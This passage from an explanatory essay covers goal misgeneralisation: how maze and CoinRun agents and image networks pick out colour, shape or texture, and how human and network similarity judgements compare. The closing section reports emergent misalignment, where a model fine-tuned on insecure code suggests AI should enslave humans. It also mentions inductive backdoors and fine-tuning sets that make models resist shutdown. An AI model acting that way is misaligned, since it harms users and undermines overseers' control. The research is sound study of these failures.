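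These experiments support the third view in one respect, because what the agents treated as similar depended on how computers store colour. It is hard to argue that "bright in the green channel" is a more natural property of things in the maze than "yellow". But agents with the same architecture, input encoding and optimiser still behaved differently. Those choices narrowed the possibilities to a few channels, and the seed determined which of them an agent followed.

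### Agents with more than one goal

The agents so far each had a single preference in each test, but an agent can also switch goals from one maze to the next. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment where they could tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. They found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act like an instruction, determining which goal the agent pursues.

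This switching is partly predictable in the cheese-seeking maze network. Mini and colleagues tried to forecast whether the network would reach the cheese using the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their forecasts were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a little over a third fewer errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese improved the forecasts even after they accounted for the number of steps, though only the steps affect how long the journey takes. Being close to the cheese on the screen therefore seems to draw the network towards it. The findings were mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions.

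This may explain how the mixture arose. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right, so the reward counted against simply going to the corner square, which often earned nothing. Heading towards the top right and then turning to the cheese once it was near would have worked in nearly all the training mazes, so the reward did not count against this combination of the two goals.

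How much data it takes to correct an agent also varies. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In the altered CoinRun levels, the coin could be far from the end, so getting the coin and reaching the end required very different routes, whereas slightly enlarging the cheese region separates the two maze goals only over the last few steps.

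An agent can also learn to pursue something as a goal when it was only a means to another goal in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so collecting every one increased the reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related effect in a language model that received its task in a prompt. After the researchers removed the only locked door, the now useless key still influenced the agent's route. The cause may be quite different, because this agent did not learn to value keys from a maze reward.

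### Preferences across hundreds of agents

Brown and Young asked whether one could predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their mazes were eight squares by eight, and each contained a goal with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then retrained eight copies of each agent, one on each black or red goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Agents whose training also included a distractor, an object that gave no reward, brought the total to 298.

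To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no earlier goal had. This made 276 kinds of test maze, with 100 runs in each.

The agents had coherent preferences, although nothing in their training required it. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing *A* over *B* depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So an agent that chooses *A* over *B* and *B* over *C* will usually choose *A* over *C*. This is compatible with Dorn and colleagues' findings, because Brown and Young averaged over 100 mazes for each pair, and an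 agent with stable averages can still switch goals from maze to maze.

Shape usually outweighed colour. Crosses had the strongest influence on what agents pursued, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

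Preferences from early training also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, although neither feature was rewarded in that stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature at the expense of the new one. For example, when an agent moved from a red diamond to a red cross, its preference for red grew, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

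### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a small model that simulates how an agent's preferences develop, leaving out the maze and the network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It describes an object as a list *x* of ten zeros and ones, one for each of four colours and six shapes. A second list of ten numbers, *w*, represents what the agent has learned so far. The value of an object, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

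$$v(x)=x\cdot Sw, \qquad P(x)=\frac{e^{v(x)}}{1+e^{v(x)}}$$

Here *S* is the saliency matrix, a ten-by-ten table of numbers that is the same for every agent. It controls how quickly agents come to value each feature, and how much training on one feature changes the value they place on another.

The model simulates training on a goal *g* by changing *w* in small steps that make *P*(*g*) larger. A bonus for unpredictable choices, with weight τ, stops the values from growing forever. If the maze contains no distractor, each step is proportional to

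$$\big(1-\tau v(g)\big)\,P(g)\,\big(1-P(g)\big)\,S^{T}g$$

The first three factors are single numbers, so every step is along the same direction, *S*ᵀ*g*. The steps shrink to nothing when *v*(*g*) reaches 1/τ. If the weights start at *w*₀, they must therefore end at

$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-g\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}g\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}g$$

Now assume that the starting weights are zero and that training has converged. Substituting this *w* into the formula for value gives, for any other object *x*,

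$$v(x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{x\cdot SS^{T}g}{\lVert S^{T}g\rVert^{2}}$$

The goal itself has value 1/τ, so the second fraction is the share of that value that carries over to *x*. Brown and Young read *SS*ᵀ as the learner's measure of similarity. It is in effect a kernel that compares objects.

A case with two features shows how this works. Suppose that each object has only one of them, and that

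$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad SS^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the goal has the first feature, then *S*ᵀ*g* = (2, 1), which has squared length 5. The similarity score between the two features is 1, so an object with the second feature gets one-fifth of the goal's value. If the goal has the second feature, then *S*ᵀ*g* = (0, 1), which has squared length 1, so an object with the first feature gets the goal's full value, even though the agent has never received a reward for it.

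The similarity score between the two features is the same in both directions, but the formula divides it by the goal's similarity to itself, which is 5 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The result therefore depends on which feature is the goal, just as the result in Tversky's example of China and North Korea depends on which country is the starting point.

In the matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, a feature's score with itself measures its strength. This score is 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Shapes are stronger than colours only on average, since red and blue are both stronger than diamonds. Given these figures and the scores between features, the formula assigns 67% of the goal's value to the cross and 33% to red after training on a red cross, and 56% to red and 44% to the diamond after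 training on a red diamond. These shares match the preferences of the two agents described above.

However, the fitted starting weights are −0.372, not zero, so untrained agents have a slight tendency not to pursue anything. With those weights, the cross still has a much higher value than red (1.63 versus −0.19). But for the red diamond, the two features are nearly equal, with red at 0.67 and the diamond at 0.76. The assumption of zero starting weights therefore matters, and the simple formula's success with the second agent may be partly luck.

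The model also shows why early goals persist. Suppose that red, diamond and cross are equally strong features, that training on one does not affect the others, and that a fully trained goal has a value of 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond ½ each. If the agent is then trained on a red cross, the object starts with a value of ½ because it is red. Training adds the remaining ½, split equally between red and cross, which leaves red at ¾ and cross at ¼. Cross would have gained ½ without the first stage. Diamond stays at ½ because the second stage has no diamonds. In the reverse order, cross would end at ½ and diamond at ¼.

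Psychologists call this pattern blocking. An animal that has already linked one signal to a reward learns little about a second signal that appears alongside it. Brown and Young drew on a theory of animal conditioning that predicts blocking.

### Testing the model's predictions

The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young scored it by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where zero is a perfect match. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A model with a separate value for every feature, fitted to each agent's own choices, used nearly 3,000 numbers and scored 0.125, the best possible score for an additive model of this kind. The 57-number model therefore achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over treating every outcome as equally likely.

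The model's predictions also worked for agents it wasn't fitted to. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the error was 0.153. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, its error on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of equal guessing.

These tests largely answer Goodman's worry about circularity. Brown and Young inferred *S* from behaviour, but they used it to predict what other agents would do, and those predictions could have failed. *Developmental cognitive interpretability*, a research agenda, applies the same standard to explanations in terms of goals and preferences, which are justified only if they predict behaviour.

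A simpler version of the model that used only the last training stage scored 0.204, much worse than the full model. So the latest reward does not determine an agent's preferences, even when the agent has learned to earn it. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order clearly mattered for some pairs of goals that shared a feature, but it explains little of the overall variation.

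Brown and Young interpret *SS*ᵀ as similarity "as judged by the policy network architecture". That goes further than their evidence, because they used only one architecture. The matrix would also reflect how they drew the shapes, which colours they chose and how the training algorithm worked. A bold cross might be easy for many kinds of learner to detect, in which case some of the explanation would lie in the pictures rather than the network.

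### Why colour won in one maze and shape in the other

Colour may often be easier for networks to use than shape because it is in the pixels, while they have to learn to recognise shapes. The image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues tested overwhelmingly followed colour. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar bias. A network favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one, a set of symbols, when both were equally present, and the symbols took by far the most passes through the training data to learn. When the researchers made the low-level cue unreliable, the network used the symbols too. However, shape won over colour in Brown and Young's mazes, which suggests that colour is not always easier.

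Size is an obvious difference. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a line or gem could shrink to between one and four coloured pixels, which leaves almost no shape to learn, while Brown and Young drew each square of the maze at 16 × 16 pixels. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the shapes were visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes and most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

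Colour channels may account for some of the rest. A red line on a black background is invisible to an agent that uses the green channel. Brown and Young's mazes must have had lighter floors, since some of their goals were black. If the floor was white, then red, blue and black objects would all have appeared dark in the green channel, and an agent using that channel could tell them apart only by shape. The same reliance on one channel could then produce a preference for colour in one maze and for shape in the other, though neither team tested this.

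The choice of objects matters too. If Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds as goals, they might well have concluded that agents follow colour rather than shape. "Colour" and "shape" are broad categories, and these networks seem to respond to something narrower, such as a signal in one channel or a pair of crossing strokes. This supports part of Goodman's argument, since the respects in which a person would call two things similar may not be the ones that matter to the learner.

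The networks also differed. The earlier maze agents had 15 convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, while Brown and Young's had three. With so many differences, we can't tell which one reversed the result.

### Chance in one agent and regularity across many

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference, while Brown and Young predicted preferences from training history alone. These findings are compatible. If half of all seeds produce agents that follow the red channel and half the green, nobody can predict which channel the next agent will follow without testing it, but the proportion following each channel will be stable across a hundred agents. Once a test has shown which channel an agent uses, its choices in other tests become easier to predict, as the regression with an R² of 0.56 suggests.

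Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history in their mazes, so it remains unclear how much the seed mattered. They argue that the many related histories partly make up for this. If the effect of red were purely random, agents trained on red crosses, red rings and red pluses would have had little in common, and the model would have predicted them badly. But the two-stage agents were retrained copies of the single-stage ones. A quirk that the red-cross agent acquired from its seed could have passed to all eight agents copied from it, and the model might then treat that quirk as an effect of training on red crosses.

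Researchers could test this directly by training 100 agents with different seeds on each of the 12 original goals, for a total of 1,200, not many more than Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. If agents with the same goal differed from one another nearly as much as agents with different goals, *SS*ᵀ would describe an average that few individual agents resembled. A designer could still use *SS*ᵀ to choose a training history that usually works, but would have to test each agent before trusting it.

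Another experiment could help separate the second view from the third. Researchers could replace the red, green and blue channels with three mixtures of them, so that yellow had its own channel. The pictures would contain the same information. If agents trained on the new channels started to treat yellow as a single feature, the encoding would be responsible. If their preferences stayed the same, the objects themselves would be the more likely explanation.

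The most demanding test of the third view would be to predict *SS*ᵀ before training any agents. Researchers could calculate an untrained network's neural tangent kernel for pictures of a red cross, a red diamond and the other objects, and compare the resulting similarity scores with the matrix fitted to behaviour. A good match would mean that a designer could estimate which features an agent will follow before training it, but a poor match would not refute the view, because the kernel changes as a network learns.

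## Do networks and people judge the same things to be similar?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents seem to have found a yellow line by its brightness in a single colour channel, which no person would do. If networks often group things differently from people, designers will often be wrong about which new cases a model will treat as familiar. Most research comparing networks with people uses photographs and words instead of games, because it is easy to ask thousands of people which pictures look alike.

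### How to compare a network with a person

The simplest method is to have people rate how alike two pictures are, for example from 1 to 7, and compare the ratings with the distances between a network's activations for the same pictures. But people may use the scale differently, so that one person gives a 5 where another would give a 3 for the same degree of similarity. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by having each participant pick which of three pictures differs most from the other two. The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that the collection contains 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people.

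To get a network's choice, researchers compute how similar its activations are for each pair of pictures. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. People's choices are noisy, so Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give each picture a probability instead. For pictures *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability that *a* is the odd one out is

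$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where *S* is the similarity of a pair and *T* controls how random the choices are. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. The best possible score is only about 67%, according to Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, because people often disagree about the same three pictures.

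A third method, representational similarity analysis, compares many items at once. Researchers make one table of the distances between every pair of items for the person and another for the network, then correlate the two. The tables can match even if the person and the network represent each item differently. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine that what seems red to one person seems green to another. These two people's tables can still match if both find red more similar to purple than to green.

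The result can depend on the type of correlation, as an invented example with three items shows:

| Pair | Distance in system A | Distance in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 4 |
| Dog and lorry | 8 | 5 |
| Cat and lorry | 9 | 9 |

Both systems rank the pairs in the same order, and both treat the lorry as the odd one out. The rank correlation is 1 because it uses only the order, while the ordinary correlation, which uses the distances, is 0.74.

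This difference matters for generalisation. Suppose both systems follow Shepard's law with *k* = 0.5, and each has learned a response to dogs. System A extends the response to cats with probability 0.61 and to lorries with probability 0.02. System B does so with probabilities 0.14 and 0.08, so it treats cats as only slightly more like dogs than lorries are. A test that records only the order of the pairs would not detect this difference, but repeated noisy choices can reveal it. If *S* is minus the distance and *T* is 1, system A picks the lorry 99.9% of the time and system B only 73%.

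### Textures and patterns that people miss

The best-known mismatch concerns texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Shown a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, people mostly answered "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". Muttenthaler and colleagues cite later studies that reduced this bias by altering the training images or using larger datasets, so the architecture did not make it unavoidable.

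Other mismatches involve patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. In one case, a change too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such networks had fitted random noise in their training data.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images, with labels that looked wrong to people, and the networks still classified new, unaltered photographs well. They called the features responsible non-robust. When they removed these features from a training set, networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture.

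*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects these findings to Goodman's riddle. Quine argued that people can place some trust in their inborn sense of similarity because natural selection shaped it. Buckner points out that, even so, some similarities that people miss might be projectible too. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A network could likewise detect a real regularity that people miss.

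But a feature can predict well without being real in this sense. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict where the light came from, even though the camera's lens produced it. Buckner used to get a migraine aura while cycling through a particular German forest. For a time, the aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. Non-robust features could likewise be artefacts of how a network processes pictures.

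He suggests two tests that could help tell them apart. One is to check whether networks built in different ways find the same feature. The other is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes, as one would expect if it played a causal role in the world. Adversarial images made for one network often fool others, which is some evidence on the first test. But most image networks have a lot in common, as did the three that Scimeca and colleagues compared, so a shared artefact could also explain this.

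People can see some of what networks respond to. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labelled as objects. When the researchers asked which label a machine would give, people guessed correctly much more often than chance. They could apparently see that a pattern resembled the labelled object without believing that it was one.

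These findings complicate the second view. Even if a good learner finds the real similarities in its data, some may be ones that its designer can't perceive and wouldn't think to test.

### Do networks agree with one another?

If the world fixes which things are similar, different networks should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, and propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on a single task, like the CoinRun agent, has a lot of room to represent things in its own way.

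Their main measure is the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned collection, they list the pictures nearest to it in a vision model and the captions nearest to its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks were more like one another.

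Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate such scores. Wide networks represent each item with more numbers, and on some measures this makes even unrelated representations look similar. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

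The correction most affected measures that compare all the distances at once. For one of these, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Better language models matched vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, as in the cat, dog and lorry example.

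Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. The original test used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so a picture's neighbours were the nearest 1% of a small collection. If only one other picture shows a car, it may be the nearest neighbour in both models because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% as neighbours at every collection size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model seem to place cars near other cars but differ on which cars are closest.

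Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. Agreement with vision models had levelled off when they measured the language models' ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used two older language benchmarks.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that much of this dispute comes from using measures of different strength. They also question part of the correction by Gröger and colleagues, because correcting the best match over all layers can remove a trend that remains in comparisons of fixed layers. In their tests at the middle and last layers, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard agreement on distances as an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the larger collection,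 in which an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ in what they compare, as well as in how local their comparisons are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which supports the hypothesis, still calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but accepts that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. The evidence is good for broad categories and much weaker for fine distinctions.

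Even if models converge, that would not prove the second view. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement among models. Models might agree because they learn from overlapping internet data, and similar architectures and optimisers might contribute too, as the third view would predict. Networks may also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Adversarial images carry over from one network to another, which suggests that networks can share a standard of similarity that people lack.

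### Are larger models closer to people?

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between a vision model's number of parameters and how often its choices on the odd-one-out task matched people's. Accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted this agreement either, with a correlation of 0.099. Agreement varied little between architectures trained with the same objective, but quite a lot when the same architecture was trained with different objectives. Training on larger and more varied data, or on pictures paired with text, generally increased agreement. The results were much the same for two other sets of human judgements, from people who had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

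These models were from 2022 or earlier, but Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also found that the number of parameters had limited influence in a later study, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They tested 77 language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, repeatedly asking each one which of two things was more similar to a third. The questions used 128 concepts, such as "lion" and "banjo". From each model's 35,000 answers, they built a map of the concepts and measured how well it fitted a map based on people's choices. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, matched people significantly better than models without it. Some measures of a network's width also predicted a better match, so some aspects of size may matter.

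More recent models still often disagree with people about what is similar. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compares people with embedding models, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how close they are. The models that handle both pictures and text agreed with people in 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, but in only 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text. They did worst on comparisons between texts. These percentages can't be compared directly with scores on the odd-one-out task.

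Larger models do not reliably come closer to human similarity judgements, although they have tended to agree more with one another about nearest neighbours. A model's training data and training objective matter more than its size. The human data are also fairly coarse. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* notes that choices in the THINGS task mostly reflect broad categories, because each trial shows three randomly selected objects. A model could match people's choices well by separating animals from tools, and still differ from them on which dogs are alike.

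People also have no single standard of similarity for a model to match, as Goodman and Tversky would have expected. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) therefore adds a fourth picture to each odd-one-out choice to set the context.

### When the wrong model fits best

Muttenthaler and colleagues also passed each network's activations through a linear map, which can stretch, shrink and mix them, and adjusted the map to match people's choices as closely as possible. This improved the scores substantially without changing the networks themselves. Models trained on pictures and text, along with one trained on a very large set of labelled images, reached 60% to 61.5%, not far below the 67% ceiling. These scores alone don't show that the networks have nearly human representations that only need reweighting.

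Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure can identify the right model. They fitted 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human choices, then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices with a realistic amount of noise. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each network's artificial choices and checked whether the network that had generated them fitted them best.

Even with 4.2 million training choices, the procedure identified the right network less than 80% of the time. With 100,000 choices, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of small-scale experiments, it succeeded less than half the time. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure is informative, but a researcher who trusted it would regularly pick the wrong network. A version of CLIP was especially likely to be chosen as the best fit for data that another network had generated. The procedure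 also could not reliably identify the type of training objective. In a test with 30 networks, the best-fitting network had the right type 73.7% of the time.

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how fitting can hide a difference in how two learners generalise. A learner that received colour at scale 2 and shape at scale 1 sorted a red square by colour, and one with the scales reversed sorted it by shape. But a linear map that halves the first number and doubles the second turns one encoding into the other. If people sorted the objects by shape, a researcher with enough data could fit either encoding to their choices equally well. Both learners would then get the same score for agreement with people, although only one of them sorts by shape as people do.

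Researchers can avoid this by using a network's own distances without fitting, but the networks then predict people's judgements much less well. Avitan and Golan found that more flexible maps gave better predictions but made it harder to tell which network was responsible. Their result undermines claims that a network sees as people do when the evidence is that a fitted version of it predicts their choices. The finding that size makes little difference is not undermined, because Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same without fitting.

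### What a match would show about goals

If a network matched people's average similarity judgements as closely as possible without any fitting, the match would be useful for searching a photo library, where people want results they see as similar. It would be much less useful for judging whether an agent has the goal its designer intended.

For example, a person could be shown three pictures from CoinRun. The first shows the character touching the coin at the right-hand wall, as in training. The second shows it touching a coin halfway through the level, and the third shows it touching the right-hand wall with no coin present. The designer would call the third the odd one out, because it is the only one that earns no reward. But someone asked only which picture looks different might well choose the second, since the other two show the same wall. An agent that matched this judgement would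 be using the wrong similarity for its task.

The person has made no mistake, because nobody specified in what respect to compare the pictures. The designer cares about a respect that may not be visually obvious. Averaging the answers of thousands of people doesn't help, because they could all be answering a different question from the designer's.

Two systems can also make the same judgements but represent things differently. Oktar and colleagues give the example of early astronomers, who could predict much the same planetary positions whether they put the Earth or the Sun at the centre. Even a shared representation may not lead to the intended behaviour, as happened with the cheese-seeking maze network.

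Better evidence would start with the designer recording what they intended before seeing how the agent behaves. For each of a set of new levels, the designer could write down which training levels call for the same action, and why. The new levels should be ones where the likely goals lead to different actions. Avitan and Golan similarly suggest comparing models of human vision on cases from outside the training distribution and on cases chosen to make the models disagree. Researchers would then compare the designer's answers with what the agent does, without adjusting either to fit the other.

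For CoinRun, this would mean moving the coin, the wall and the end of the level separately, and adding objects that look like coins but earn nothing. If the agent acted as the designer had specified in every case, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned the intended goal than any score on photographs. The test would still cover only the features that the designer thought to vary, and the work on non-robust features suggests that an agent could be relying on a feature that people can't see.

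## What does a language model take a narrow training set to be an example of?

Suppose a developer trains a language model on several thousand medical questions, each paired with a harmful answer. Because every question is medical, the examples fit the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful advice about anything" equally well. The CoinRun levels also fit more than one goal. But the CoinRun network started from random numbers, whereas a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing. Developers call this earlier stage pre-training, and they use "fine-tuning" for further training on a smaller, more specific set.

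Jan Betley and colleagues came across the best-known result by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The answers never warned the user about the security holes (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*). When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026. Asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

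The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but most of its answers to the unrelated questions were still acceptable. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert, says that the rate of harmful answers reached about 50% in more capable models and rose when a question's format resembled the training data, such as a request for a reply in a code template. He adds that such a model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. "Be harmful" is therefore too coarse a description of what the model learned, much as "go to the end" was for the CoinRun agent.

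### Harmful data and harmless data

Whether emergent misalignment counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on the intended goal. If the designer wanted a helpful and harmless assistant, the training data were wrong, because they showed an assistant putting its users at risk. Goal misgeneralisation requires correct feedback by definition, so this case doesn't qualify, though it does show how broadly a model generalises from bad training data. Someone who wanted a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally could claim to have given correct feedback, but few developers want such a model.

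Harmless training data provide cleaner cases. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. The model then took on a 19th-century persona, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Suppose the designer had wanted a model that uses old names for birds and is otherwise up to date. Every training answer would have been correct, but it would also have fit the rule "write as if it were the 19th century". A model that then described 19th-century technology as the latest thing would still be fluent, but it would be following the wrong rule. This comes close to goal misgeneralisation in Shah and colleagues' sense.

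Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, use another dataset with no obvious harm in it. The assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and fine-tuning on these answers also produces misaligned behaviour. The model may therefore be generalising from something broader than harm, perhaps from being at odds with what most people like. As with the three coloured discs in Goodman's example, several training sets can have similar effects without all sharing one feature.

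### Training a narrow solution

Models can learn to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, but they rarely do so without help. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared models they had trained to behave this way with models whose bad behaviour spread beyond medical advice.

To get the narrow kind, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine. If *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ the model being trained, the quantity to minimise has the form

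$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{other domains}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_0,\,p_\theta\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next word and grows as those probabilities move apart. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

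In early runs, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 6,000 bad medical answers gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. A model trained with the penalty gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked much less well. Emergent misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to remove the misalignment, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

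Soligo and colleagues then asked why training without the penalty leads to the general solution. They found that the general solution is more efficient, reaching a lower loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the model. It is also more stable. When they added noise to what each model had learned, the narrow solution got worse faster, and when they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. The general solution also has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data.

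The general solution the models found had a lower loss on the medical answers than the narrow one. This is an important difference from CoinRun, where both candidate goals earned the same reward. In principle, though, a perfect narrow rule would fit the medical answers as well as the general one.

One possible explanation is that a narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and occasional misses raise the loss a lot. For example, suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on 95% of medical questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives it a probability of only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.83. However, language models are very good at recognising medical questions,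 so it is unclear why they would miss enough of them to matter.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the narrow data equally well but was better aligned in general. They did not find one among the strong runs. They could use the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later receive misaligned answers, so at least part of the pattern existed before the model was trained on the harmful examples.

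These results favour the third view of similarity, because how a model generalises from a fixed set of examples depends on what the model was like before training on them. The second view also has a role, because pre-training on human writing shaped the model. People who are callous about a patient's health may well be callous about other things, and a model trained on what people write could have learned that pattern. Goodman's idea of entrenchment also fits better here than in CoinRun, because a language model has learned from millions of uses of "harmful" and very few of "harmful about medicine and decent about everything else".

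### Could anyone have predicted it?

Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. This is good evidence that the result was surprising, and that people's sense of which tasks are similar was a poor guide to which tasks the model treated as similar.

Ye and colleagues tested prediction on many more cases. They built an automated search for fine-tuning sets that look ordinary but have side effects, such as making the model resist shutdown or act distressed. The search produced 6,575 sets of about 150 examples each. One set consists of answers to everyday questions, and a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

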